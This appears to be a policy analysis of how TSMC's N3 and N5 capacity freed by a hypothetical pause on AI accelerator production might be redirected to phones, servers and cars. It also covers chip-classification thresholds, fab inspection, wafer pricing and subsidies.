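Host processors such as Vera feed data to the accelerators and run the operating system. Each Vera serves two Rubins, while many other designs use one host for every four accelerators. An N3 wafer yields about 6 Rubins or, as Chiam and colleagues estimate, 14 of Google's TPU v7s. A million AI wafers would yield 6 to 14 million accelerators, and these would need about 2 to 7 million hosts a year. That is 5% to 18% of the server processor market, not counting hosts for accelerators made on N5.

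AI agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task by using other software, also need ordinary processors (CPUs). The model runs on accelerators, but searching a database, compiling code or opening a web page takes a CPU. TSMC said in July that agents were causing a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centres. The company expects to benefit whichever instruction set becomes most common, because nearly all the companies that design such processors are its customers.

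Previously, AI had if anything hurt the server processor market. SemiAnalysis found that revenue stayed fairly flat for years while cloud companies spent on GPUs. AMD has since doubled its forecast for the market to $120 billion, citing AI agents, according to Fusion Worldwide. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* reports that Intel also attributes much of its growth to agents.

These companies gain from attributing demand to AI when they talk to investors, but some evidence suggests that ordinary demand has risen too. Chiam and colleagues expected many cloud and business servers to become due for replacement in 2026, starting a cycle of several years. AMD's sales to businesses more than doubled, with new customers in banking, retail and healthcare. An executive at a company that builds Intel systems for business customers told Martin that these customers were not yet building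 data centres for agents.

The same executive had not seen the shortages Intel describes. He suspected that large server makers had secured enough chips for business customers, while the big cloud companies were buying everything else they could find. If he is right, most of the unfilled orders come from AI and the cloud.

A server maker's employee told Nikkei Asia that demand for general-purpose server processors could rise by nearly 15% in 2026, as 3DTested relays. Some of that demand may come from AI, since Intel says the AI boom is increasing demand for what it calls "traditional compute", according to TrendForce.

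No published count divides server processors by use. Annual x86 sales have risen by about 5 million in a year, and a reasonable guess is that AI agents account for 2 to 5 million processors, in addition to the host processors. That leaves around 30 million a year for websites, company databases, scientific work and other ordinary computing.

### Two kinds of pause

If governments stopped frontier training and accelerator production but let companies keep building data centres and running existing models, orders for host processors would mostly disappear. Existing agents would keep running, and accelerators previously used for training could run more of them.

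AMD expects its server revenue to double again in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%*. If unit sales again rose by half as revenue doubled, AMD would need wafers for another 5 or 6 million processors. But that forecast assumes a growing supply of accelerators, and the halt would freeze that supply. Agents could then add to processor demand only by using more processors per accelerator. For each million accelerators that moved from one processor for every two accelerators to one for each, data centres would need 500,000 more processors, which would take 7,000 wafers.

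Some of this demand would end in any pause. Chiam and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the causes of rising processor demand. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks in thousands of simulated environments, many of which run on ordinary processors.

A wider pause would also forbid new AI data centres. Agents would then run on existing machines, whose owners would buy only replacements. Companies might move some recently installed processors to ordinary work, which would reduce new orders further.

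The table gives rough estimates for a year in which TSMC has spare capacity and memory is no longer scarce. The estimates assume that cheaper chips lead ordinary buyers to order 5% to 15% more, and that 10% to 25% of Xeon SP buyers switch to processors made by TSMC. They leave out host processors on N3 because the surplus estimated at the start already includes their wafers.

| Change in wafers a year | Training stops, data centres grow | Data-centre growth stops too |
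|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replacement and growth | +20,000 to +60,000 | +20,000 to +60,000 |
| Buyers switching from Intel | +20,000 to +45,000 | +20,000 to +45,000 |
| New processors for agents | +20,000 to +140,000 | none |
| Loss of present orders for agents | none | −30,000 to −55,000 |
| Loss of host processors on N5 and N2 | −15,000 to −40,000 | −15,000 to −40,000 |
| **Total** | **+20,000 to +230,000** | **−55,000 to +60,000** |

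Demand for server processors to run AI agents accounts for most of the difference between the columns. These processors would be the largest potential source of orders in the narrower pause, but governments would have to accept that some of the redirected capacity still served AI. Intel's new supply in late 2027 would also make switching less attractive, so the upper figures for that row depend on a pause beginning soon.

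### AI computing power per wafer

Whether governments should count a chip as civilian depends partly on how much AI work it could do if someone misused it. One measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840. Scher and colleagues use the H100 as their unit of computing power.

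The next table applies the measure to whole wafers. It uses published speeds and die sizes where these exist, excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros, and ignores defects. The Turin figure assumes every core runs its widest arithmetic instructions at the base clock speed. The phone figure covers only the part of the processor that Apple built for AI and assumes 8-bit operations.

| Chip | Chips per wafer | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents per wafer |
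|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 accelerator, two dies | 32 | 36,000 | 73 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming chip | 70 | 6,700 | 30 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 gaming chip | 228 | 2,000 | 28 |
| Recent iPhone processor | 640 | 280 | 11 |
| AMD Turin, 128 cores | 57 | 700 | 2.5 |

The phone chip uses N3, while the others use nodes in the N5 family. An accelerator on N3, such as Rubin, would widen the gap. Despite the difference in nodes, the order is clear, and the phone chip is closer to an AI chip than the server processor is. Server processors devote most of their area to running varied programs quickly, while a phone chip has a block dedicated to the matrix multiplications that neural networks use.

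Judging civilian chips by peak speed overstates the danger they pose. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. A B200 can read its memory at 8 terabytes a second and has fast links to other accelerators, while an RTX 5090 reads at 1.8 terabytes a second and communicates through an ordinary computer slot. Phone chips are even less suited to training, and they are spread among millions of owners. Scher and colleagues nevertheless argue that operations per second matter more than memory or other specifications.

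Their draft allows a rough check on that view. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach its training limit of 10²⁴ operations. 10,000 RTX 5090s would have the computing power of about 4,200 H100s and could reach the limit in three days if they worked as efficiently. Slow connections between the cards might extend that to weeks. Either way, a government could not treat a large purchase of gaming cards as harmless.

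The extra graphics chips are a small part of the plan. The earlier estimate for consumer graphics was at most 90,000 wafers a year, which would contain about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 73 million in a million wafers of B200s. Governments could cap the number of graphics wafers and only slightly reduce the total capacity redirected.

### Where the legal lines fall

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It lists GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (the AI blocks found in phones and laptops), and adds that the term may cover other hardware that people could effectively repurpose. Read literally, the definition might include every new iPhone processor.

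The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so it relies on the size of a cluster. A group of AI chips comes under monitoring if its combined computing power exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, a TPP of 253,440, and the chips either share a site, work together over a network, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. Governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

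That works for data centres, where an inspector can see what the owner has assembled. A fab cannot use it to decide which wafers to stop, because a chip leaving the production line is not yet part of any cluster. A halt on accelerator production therefore needs a definition that applies to each chip, or at least to each design.

US export rules use thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) that the Commerce Department introduced in October 2023. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower category covers some weaker data-centre chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

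| Chip | TPP | US thresholds | Number needed to exceed the draft's cluster limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | covered | 8 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,700 | covered | 38 |
| RTX 5070 gaming card | 2,000 | exempt | about 130 |
| Intel Xeon 6 with 128 cores and matrix units | 4,200 | unclear | about 60 |
| Nvidia Thor driving computer | 4,100 | exempt if sold for cars | about 60 |
| Recent iPhone processor | 280 | exempt | about 900 |

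The two gaming cards have nearly the same AI computing power per wafer, but only the larger one exceeds the limit, which is a weakness of setting limits per chip. The density test is meant to catch designers who split a powerful chip into smaller ones. The RTX 5070, with a density of about 7.5, would fail that test if consumer products were not exempt. Companies also design products to stay under such limits. In China, Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 D, a slower version of its previous flagship card designed to stay just below 4,800.

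Intel's Xeon is also hard to classify because each core includes a unit for multiplying matrices, which lets the processor run AI models without an accelerator. At its base clock speed of 2 gigahertz, its calculated performance falls in the lower US category, and at a slightly higher speed it would pass the 4,800 threshold. But the rule's examples include graphics, tensor and neural processors, not CPUs. The Xeon is a bigger problem for the draft agreement, because 30 ordinary servers with two such processors each come close to the cluster limit. If the definition of AI chips included CPUs like this, inspectors would have to monitor most of the world's data centres.

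AMD's plans raise the same problem, even without matrix units. Kovar describes Helion, a rack with 144 Venice processors and no accelerators that AMD is promoting as the market for AI agents grows. If each Venice core can do as much AI arithmetic as a Turin core, one rack has about 13 H100-equivalents and two racks exceed the limit.

Driving computers such as Nvidia's Thor are specialised AI chips by almost any definition, since they run neural networks. Thor counts as civilian because the buyer installs it in a car, but a hundred of them racked together would be a covered cluster.

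A workable rule might allow unlimited production of phone chips and server processors, set a quota for graphics and driving chips, and forbid everything else above a low threshold of performance density. The quota would need to count wafers or TPP summed across all chips, because companies could get around a per-chip limit by making smaller chips. No government has published such a rule, and chip companies would dispute which category each product belongs in.

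### What an inspector could check at the fab

Mask sets are the best place to begin inspection, because a fab cannot make a chip without them. An inspector could register every set, keep a digital fingerprint of the design files and require the fab to account for each wafer by the masks used on it. A production line declared as making only phone chips would then have no legitimate reason to load masks for any other kind of chip.

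Die size is even easier to verify, since the dies are visible on the finished wafer. An inspector can tell 640 small dies from 65 large ones without the design files. Under a microscope, an accelerator also shows large blocks of repeated matrix units, and circuits along its edges that connect to HBM. Inspectors could compare a few dies from each batch with the registered design.

As a separate check, inspectors could count orders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging and very large substrates at the memory makers and packaging plants, and look for a mismatch with the fab's records.

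A US rule from January 2025 already requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless an approved company designed them or a trusted packager confirms that they have a low transistor count, initially under 30 billion. A recent iPhone processor has about 20 billion transistors and would pass. A large Turin server processor has more than 130 billion and would have to qualify through its designer. The transistor count can therefore clear phone chips, but it does not separate server processors from accelerators.

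All these checks have gaps. The features that identify today's accelerators may not last, as the notes from If Anyone Builds It concede. Some AI chips already do without HBM. Groq's chips, for example, keep the model in memory on the processor die. A designer could also split an accelerator into small dies of unremarkable size, as AMD does with its server processors, although the matrix units would still be visible.

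A chip with two legitimate uses is the hardest case to detect at the fab. Nvidia puts the same die in the RTX 5090 and in the RTX PRO 6000, which it sells for servers. The two products use identical masks and wafers, and differ only in memory, settings and the rest of the card. An inspector who approved a wafer as civilian would not know where its chips went. Governments would have to follow the chips to the card makers and their customers, or exclude the die from the civilian category.

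Confidentiality may be a larger obstacle than technical difficulty. Mask data contain a company's entire chip design, and Apple or AMD would resist showing them to inspectors from a rival country. Fingerprints of the files would reveal little, but someone would still have to examine each design once to decide what kind of chip it was.

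## Demand from cars

Cars would take few of the redirected wafers, perhaps up to 20,000 a year at first and 25,000 to 120,000 a year by the third year of a pause. Nearly all the chips in a car use processes much older than N5. The main exceptions are the processors that run the cockpit screens and the driving-assistance functions. A new processor of this kind takes roughly two to four years to design and qualify, so a short pause could end before carmakers ordered any.

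### The chips in a car

Some modern cars contain thousands of chips, according to DW. Many of them sit in small control units that each do one job, such as firing the airbags or moving a window. A typical unit has a microcontroller (a small computer that stores its program on the same die), analogue chips that read sensors and regulate voltage, and power transistors that switch the current.

| Chip | Job | Typical process |
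|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | runs a control unit | 28 to 250 nm |
| Analogue and power-management chips | read sensors, regulate voltage | 40 to 800 nm |
| Optical chips | detect light, operate switches | 65 to 180 nm |
| Power transistors | switch current to motors and lamps | specialised older lines |
| Cockpit computer | runs screens, maps and voice control | N7, N5 and the first N3 designs |
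| Driving computer | interprets camera images, steers and brakes | 8 nm, N7 and N5 |

The ranges for the first three rows come mostly from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), which lists the nodes where buyers had most trouble getting chips in 2021, so they are examples rather than a complete list. The American chipmakers' trade association says that about 65% of the car industry's annual chip demand is for chips made at 90 nanometres and above (SIA, 2024).

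Cars need many chips but bring foundries little money. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* cites an estimate that TSMC made 70% of the microprocessors for cars' control units, while only 3% of TSMC's revenue came from the car industry.

### Why most car chips gain nothing from N3

Moving a chip to a newer node lowers its cost only if the die shrinks by a larger factor than the wafer price rises. Suppose a 40-nanometre wafer costs roughly $2,500 and an N3 wafer costs the $18,000 used earlier. Ignoring defects, a 40-nanometre wafer holds about 6,900 microcontrollers of 10 mm², at 36 cents each. On N3, the digital logic would shrink to almost nothing, but the analogue circuits and metal contacts would stay nearly the same size. If those circuits and contacts occupy 4 mm², an N3 wafer holds at most 17,300 dies, at a cost of at least $1.04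 each.

Many other car chips can't be made on N3 because they have to handle high voltages. N3 transistors run at about 0.7 volts, and a few volts would destroy them. A car battery supplies 12 volts, with much higher spikes, and the motor of an electric car usually runs at 400 or 800 volts. Chip companies therefore make these chips on processes such as BCD, which puts analogue, logic and high-voltage transistors on one die.

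Microcontrollers also need memory that keeps the program when the power is off. The usual kind, embedded flash, is very hard to build below about 28 nanometres. In the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, called 28 nanometres the long-term "sweet spot" for embedded memory. A microcontroller made on N3 would probably need a separate memory chip, which would add cost and another part that can fail.

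Redesign adds a fixed cost. An N3 mask set might cost $20 million, or $2 per chip if a company sells ten million of them. That $2 is more than five times the cost of the 40-nanometre die in the example, and it doesn't include engineers' pay. The company would then have to qualify the new chip and persuade carmakers to change a part that already works.

TSMC could not easily run these old processes on idle N3 lines either. The lines lack the equipment for embedded flash and high-voltage transistors, and their costly EUV scanners would go unused.

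### Cockpit and driving computers

The car chips that benefit from newer nodes are those for driving assistance and cockpit screens, as S&P Global explains. Nvidia's Thor driving computer, which governments might put under a quota, is made on a node in the N5 family. Renesas has designed a car processor for N3A, the automotive variant of N3.

Wafer demand for these computers is roughly:

wafers a year = cars built × share of cars with the computer ÷ working dies per wafer

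There are no good public figures for the share of cars with a leading-edge computer, or for average die size. The table assumes 90 million new cars a year, one chip of each kind per car and 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| | Cockpit computer | Driving computer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed die area | 150 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Working dies per wafer | about 360 | about 96 |
| Wafers if 10% of new cars have one | 25,000 | 94,000 |
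| Wafers if all new cars have one | 250,000 | 940,000 |

If every new car had a leading-edge cockpit computer and a leading-edge driving computer, cars would use about 1.2 million wafers a year, roughly as many as AI uses on N3. Cars could therefore become a large market for leading-edge chips in the long run. Today they use far fewer wafers, about 85,000 a year if 15% of new cars have the cockpit computer and 5% have the driving computer, and some of those wafers come from Samsung.

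Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Using Sub-7nm ICs In Automotive* says that most new vehicles are at level 2 or 3 of driving automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Many level 2 cars need only a small camera processor made on an older node, so the share need not be much larger than 5%.

TSMC's accounts give an upper limit on the number of leading-edge wafers it now sells for cars. Cars brought in 4% of its $40.2 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $6.4 billion at an annual rate. At $18,000 per wafer, that would buy about 357,000 wafers a year. The true number of leading-edge wafers must be much lower, since the revenue also covers microcontrollers and other chips on older nodes. The guess of 85,000 wafers would account for about a quarter of the car revenue.

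A pause would not quickly add much to this demand. A car needs only one or two of these computers, and cheaper wafers would hardly affect its price. In the first year, carmakers might fit existing computers to a few more models, which could take up to 20,000 extra wafers. By the third year, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of cars with a leading-edge cockpit computer would add 25,000 wafers, and the same rise for driving computers would add another 94,000.

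### How a chip qualifies for use in a car

Car chips must meet requirements for quality, reliability and functional safety, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Long And Detailed Road To Automotive Compliance*. Functional safety means that a fault should not endanger anyone. Its standard, ISO 26262, has four levels, from A for the least hazardous functions to D for the most hazardous. Designers may need to duplicate circuits so that one copy can check the other, which makes the die larger and the design work longer.

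When the first wafers come back, the chip company runs the stress tests in AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council. Several of these tests require samples from three production lots, to catch faults that appear in only some batches. Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues write that the standard has four grades, 0 to 3, for different temperature ranges, and that it encourages companies to reuse data from related chips. A company with a similar chip already on the node can therefore skip some tests.

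In the operating-life test, the company runs 231 chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C, according to Monolithic Power Systems (2022), a maker of power chips. Heat speeds up ageing, and engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

E is the energy needed to start the failure, often taken as 0.7 electronvolts, and k is Boltzmann's constant. T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures in kelvin during use and during the test. Monolithic Power Systems gives the example of a chip that runs for 12,000 hours at an average of 87°C, which is about two hours a day for 15 years. The formula gives an acceleration of 8.6, so the test would have to last about 1,400 hours, or eight weeks, to represent that lifetime.

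Other tests take about as long. One keeps chips under voltage for 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity, according to ASM International, while others heat and cool them hundreds of times. The whole set typically takes a year or more for a new design, or four months if the tests run at the same time, according to a test-equipment announcement in EEJournal (2018). The four-month figure is a sales claim but a reasonable lower bound.

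The supplier then submits a production part approval process (PPAP) file, which the customer must accept before the supplier can ship the part. Each file covers a single part number, according to Texas Instruments' *Automotive PPAP FAQs*. The customer is often a parts maker, which builds the chip into a control unit and seeks the carmaker's approval for that unit.

| Step for a civilian design ported to an automotive N3 process | Months |
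|---|---|
| Porting and safety design | 12–18 |
| Masks and prototype wafers | 3–6 |
| Stress tests | 4–12 |
| Approval by the parts maker and carmaker | 3–12 |
| **Total before volume production** | **22–48** |

The design and wafer times are the estimates used earlier for phone chips, and the approval time is also an estimate. One real case falls within the total. The chip designer EnSilica received first silicon of a custom car chip after 11 months and completed PPAP in under two and a half years, according to Design & Reuse. In Electronic Design, the company reports less than 24 months for what seems to be the same chip. That chip used a BCD process with high-voltage transistors, and a large N3 processor could well take longer.

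During a pause of one or two years, carmakers could order only chips they had already qualified or nearly finished qualifying. For the cockpit, where a fault is less dangerous, they might save time by adapting a phone processor and testing the complete module. According to McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*, even for an existing car chip, moving production to another site usually adds six months, and changing manufacturer adds a year or more.

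### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

The last major car chip shortage shows that leading-edge capacity does little to help carmakers. TSMC's customers cut orders for car chips in the third quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit car sales, and ordered again from the fourth quarter. By then, chips on mature nodes such as 40 and 55 nanometres were in short supply, according to EE Times' *Auto industry chip shortages reflect wider shortfall* (2021). Car chips share production lines with the power-management chips, display drivers and sensors used in other products, according to IEEE Spectrum, so carmakers had to compete with electronics companies for the same wafers.

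Microcontrollers that normally took 12 to 16 weeks to make had lead times of 26 weeks, and sometimes 38, according to IHS Markit (2021). The U.S. Department of Commerce found that buyers' median stock of the chips that were hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. With stocks that low, a chip plant that closed for a few weeks could stop production at a car factory on another continent.

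TSMC responded by moving wafers from other customers to car chips. Early in 2021 it offered more capacity to at least one car-chip designer, though not enough to meet demand, according to a source cited by the South China Morning Post. In the first half of the year it made about 30% more microcontrollers than a year earlier. In July it told investors that it expected to make close to 60% more for the whole year than in 2020, and about 30% more than in 2018.

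TSMC predicted in the same call that its customers' shortage would ease greatly starting that quarter. But it said that a chip takes at least six months to pass through several layers of suppliers into a car, so chips made in July would reach carmakers in January at the earliest. Volkswagen's plant at Emden was still closed in December and lost 70 days of production over the year, according to PCIM's *These are the latest developments on the chip shortage in 2021* (2021). In January 2022, companies that had replied to the U.S. Department of Commerce still did not expect the shortage to end within six months.

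New factories took longer still. TSMC planned to start making 28-nanometre chips at an expanded site in Nanjing in the second half of 2022 and to reach 40,000 wafers a month by mid-2023. S&P Global's *Global chip famine, now or forever?* put the cost at $2.8 billion, compared with the $100 billion TSMC planned to invest in total over three years. It noted that carmakers were mainly short of 40- to 90-nanometre chips, while TSMC's most prominent American plans were for 5- and 3-nanometre chips.

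TSMC's N7 and N5 nodes provided 49% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2021, but carmakers could not use that capacity for the microcontrollers they were short of. The comparison with a pause is imperfect because those nodes were busy too, so nobody offered carmakers cheap wafers on them. Even if someone had, redesigning and qualifying the chips would have taken about as long as building new capacity on mature nodes.

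### Car chip supply since 2025

The next disruption involved even simpler chips. In October 2025 Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of basic components such as diodes, told carmakers and their suppliers that it could no longer guarantee deliveries, according to the German carmakers' association (VDA, 2025). It later stopped sending wafers to its plant in China, which packages and tests most of its car chips (Tom's Hardware, *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*).

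Other companies make equivalent parts, and S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* says they are much easier to replace than microcontrollers. Getting the replacements approved still caused delays. One parts maker had found alternatives for 95% of its volumes, but its customers had not yet approved them, according to Daily Sabah. European carmakers expected approval and the build-up of production to take "several months", while stocks would last only weeks, according to the European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*. N3 wafers would not have helped, since a diode needs none of the node's features.

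By July 2026 most mature nodes had spare capacity. Wei said on TSMC's call that only the segments related to AI were short, mainly image sensors and the 180- and 90-nanometre power-management chips that AI data centres use in large numbers. Demand elsewhere was not very strong. Carmakers buy power-management chips made on the same kinds of production lines, so a pause that stopped data-centre growth could improve carmakers' supply without any redirection of capacity.

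Wei also said TSMC was increasing its mature capacity, but only for more valuable products. It is adding capacity for image sensors in Japan and for car and industrial chips in Germany. About 10% of its 2026 capital budget, some $6 billion, goes to such specialty processes. The reported plan to convert 28-nanometre lines in Taichung to 4-nanometre production would reduce mature capacity. In a pause, TSMC could cancel that conversion and keep the lines for microcontrollers, although it has little reason to do so while demand is weak.

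Memory from the redirected HBM lines might be more useful to carmakers than processor wafers, because cockpit and driving computers need DRAM. If new cars averaged 8 gigabytes each, 90 million of them would need about 6 billion gigabits a year, or 1.5% of 2026 demand. The HBM lines could supply many times that amount.

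## Prices, contracts and whether the orders fill the fabs

Civilian buyers would probably not fill the fabs in the first year of a pause. They might buy 45,000 to 740,000 extra wafers that year and 320,000 to 1.3 million by the third. AI uses about a million wafers a year on N3, and perhaps two million including N5. TSMC could sell more by cutting its prices, but it might lose money because existing customers would want the same discount. Governments that wanted full production lines would therefore probably have to pay for them.

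### The combined estimate

The table adds up the earlier estimates for each market. The phone row includes Apple's unfilled orders for Mac processors, and the server row uses the same range for both years.

| Extra wafers a year | First year, low | First year, high | Third year, low | Third year, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 100,000 | 350,000 | 250,000 | 670,000 |
| PCs and consumer graphics | 0 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 290,000 |
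| Servers, if data centres keep growing | 20,000 | 230,000 | 20,000 | 230,000 |
| Cars | 0 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 120,000 |
| **Total** | **120,000** | **740,000** | **395,000** | **1,310,000** |
| **Total if data-centre growth stops too** | **45,000** | **570,000** | **320,000** | **1,140,000** |

The middle of these ranges is 300,000 to 430,000 wafers in the first year and 730,000 to 850,000 in the third. Many of the new orders, such as those for gaming cards and server processors, would go to the N5 family, so comparing the third-year figures with only the million AI wafers on N3 would overstate how much of the surplus they fill. Epoch AI's estimate of what AI accelerators consume includes wafers from both node families. The middle estimates would fill about a fifth of a two-million-wafer surplus in the first year and about two-fifths in the third.

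The N3 surplus may also be closer to 1.2 million wafers, because TechNode put the node's second-quarter 2026 capacity at the upper end of the range used earlier.

The table leaves out some buyers, including makers of games consoles, network equipment, smart watches and bitcoin-mining machines. Console makers are probably the largest of them. Twenty million consoles a year, each with a 250 mm² chip, would use about 120,000 wafers, but console makers change processors only once every several years. Makers of mining machines would readily buy cheap wafers, though governments might object to the electricity the machines use.

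It also leaves out the orders that older lines would lose as phones moved to N3, and its high totals assume enough memory for all the new devices.

Some of the orders already exist. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for leading-edge wafers at 110% to 120% of capacity. Even if all the unmet demand came from civilian customers, it would fill at most a third of the N3 capacity that AI would free up. AI companies account for much of the unmet demand, so the real share is smaller.

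### What an N3 wafer costs to make

An N3 wafer sold for about $19,500 in July 2026, according to Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike*. Sha's *TSMC Is Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand* puts N3 wafers at $18,000 to $20,000 and N2 wafers at more than $30,000. MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC plans to raise prices by 5% to 10% from January 2027.

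TSMC does not publish its cost per wafer, but its 2025 accounts show costs for the company as a whole. Manufacturing costs were 40% of revenue. Depreciation, which spreads the price of buildings and machines over the years they are used, was 18% of revenue, nearly all of it included in manufacturing costs. Research, sales and administration were another 9%.

The first column below applies those proportions to a $19,500 wafer. The proportions probably understate depreciation on N3, where the machines are newer than average, so the second column assumes a fab that costs $20 billion, makes 50,000 wafers a month and depreciates over five years.

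| Cost per N3 wafer | Company-wide proportions | New fab |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $3,500 | $6,700 |
| Other manufacturing costs | $4,300 | $4,300 |
| Research, sales and administration | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| **Full cost** | **$9,600** | **$12,800** |

Most of these costs are fixed, so TSMC pays them whether or not it makes the wafer. The variable costs are mainly blank wafers, chemicals, gases, spare parts and some of the electricity. Much of the electricity is fixed because the fab has to keep its air clean even when the machines are idle. The rest of this section assumes that variable costs come to $3,000 a wafer.

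If a customer offered $8,000 per wafer, TSMC would record a loss of $1,600 to $4,800 on each one but have $5,000 left after paying for materials. An idle machine would earn nothing, so TSMC would do better to accept, provided that the sale did not affect its other prices. An offer of $2,500 would not cover the materials, so TSMC would do better to leave the machine idle. Full cost still matters in the long run, because a foundry that never recovers it cannot replace its machines.

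### How far the price would have to fall

The price needed to sell the surplus depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is the same at every price:

clearing price = present price × (1 + extra wafers ÷ present civilian wafers)^(−1/elasticity)

There seems to be no published elasticity for leading-edge wafers, but phone sales give some indication. On IDC's figures, the average phone price rises 29% in 2026 while shipments fall 14%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. The true figure is probably higher, perhaps 1, because part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones leaving the market.

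Even so, cheaper wafers would hardly affect phone sales. A working phone die costs about $38 at the present wafer price, or 6% to 7% of the price of an average phone. Halving the wafer price would cut the phone's price by about 3% and raise sales by about 3%.

Most of the extra demand would have to come from companies choosing N3 over an older process or a rival foundry, and these companies respond slowly to price. Sha reports that MediaTek paid 24% more and Qualcomm 16% more for the wafers in their latest flagship processors, yet both still used N3. Qualcomm is now considering Samsung for a later chip, however. A price elasticity of 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for the first year, and one between 1 and 2 for the third.

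The next table starts from present civilian use of about 700,000 N3 wafers a year at $19,500.

| Extra wafers to sell in a year | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $10,600 | $14,400 | $16,700 |
| 500,000 | $6,600 | $11,400 | $14,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,300 | $8,000 | $12,500 |

To sell all one million wafers in the first year, TSMC would have to cut the price by more than 80%, almost to variable cost. Even then some wafers might go unsold, because a company without an N3 design cannot use them at any price. By the third year the price might settle between $8,000 and $12,500, which is below the full cost of a wafer from a new fab. This table uses prices to estimate the same demand as the combined estimate, so adding the two wafer counts would count that demand twice.

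### Why TSMC might prefer idle lines

The calculation assumes that every customer pays the new price. At an elasticity of 1, TSMC would sell 1.7 million wafers at $8,000 instead of 700,000 at $19,500. Its revenue would be $13.7 billion either way, but it would spend another $3 billion on materials. It would make more profit by keeping its price high and leaving the machines idle. TSMC can do that because it has little competition at the leading edge. Memory makers could not, since three large companies sell nearly the same DRAM.

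At an elasticity of 2, selling the extra million wafers at $12,500 each would bring in $7.6 billion more revenue, or $4.6 billion after the cost of materials. A general price cut could therefore be profitable once chip companies have had time to move their designs.

TSMC could avoid much of the loss by offering discounts only on new orders. The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* reports that its price increases already vary by customer and product, and MacRumors reports a premium of 10% to 15% on high-performance computing orders that exceed the customer's forecast. During a pause, TSMC could instead offer a discount to phone makers that order more than before. However, Apple would press for the lower price on all its wafers, and other customers could cancel old orders and resubmit them as new ones.

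### What a subsidy would have to cover

The cost to governments depends on how much of the chipmaker's loss they want to cover. If TSMC sold a million extra wafers at $8,000 each and kept its old price for everyone else, a subsidy that brought its income from the extra wafers up to their full cost would cost $1.6 billion to $4.8 billion a year. A subsidy that replaced all the revenue it had earned from AI customers would cost $11.5 billion.

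Paying TSMC the same profit to keep the lines idle would cost $16.5 billion, which is the $19.5 billion of lost revenue minus the $3 billion TSMC would save on materials. Redirection would save governments about $5 billion a year if they had promised to compensate TSMC fully. If they had made no promise, they would pay nothing for idle lines, and the argument for a subsidy would be that it keeps the workforce and suppliers together.

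Governments could also buy chips themselves. At full cost, 250,000 wafers would come to between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion and would yield about 127 million phone processors. Turning those into phones at $300 each would cost $38 billion, because the processor is a small part of a phone's cost, and many of the phones would replace ones people would have bought anyway. Public purchases make more sense for things governments already need, such as school laptops and servers for public services.

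### Contracts with AI customers

AI companies have already promised to buy much of this capacity. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 (*Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of its accounts) to $95.2 billion three months later (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*) and $390 billion by 25 October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Of the $390 billion, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following year.

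These commitments have usually covered wafers and packaging at TSMC as well as HBM, but memory now accounts for most of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) put memory at up to $160 billion of the $279 billion outstanding in July, and Nvidia attributes most of the increase since then to memory. A halt would therefore break larger contracts at the memory makers than at TSMC. The memory makers could sell the redirected DRAM while it was scarce, so their loss would be the difference between the contract price and the market price.

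Some customers also pay TSMC in advance "to retain specified capacity at our fabs", according to its annual report as quoted by TechSoda. These payments came to NT$291.1 billion, or about $9 billion, in 2024. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) relays a Chinese report that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer, requires cash for any part of an order above it, and considers how far the customer's data centres have progressed before allocating wafers.

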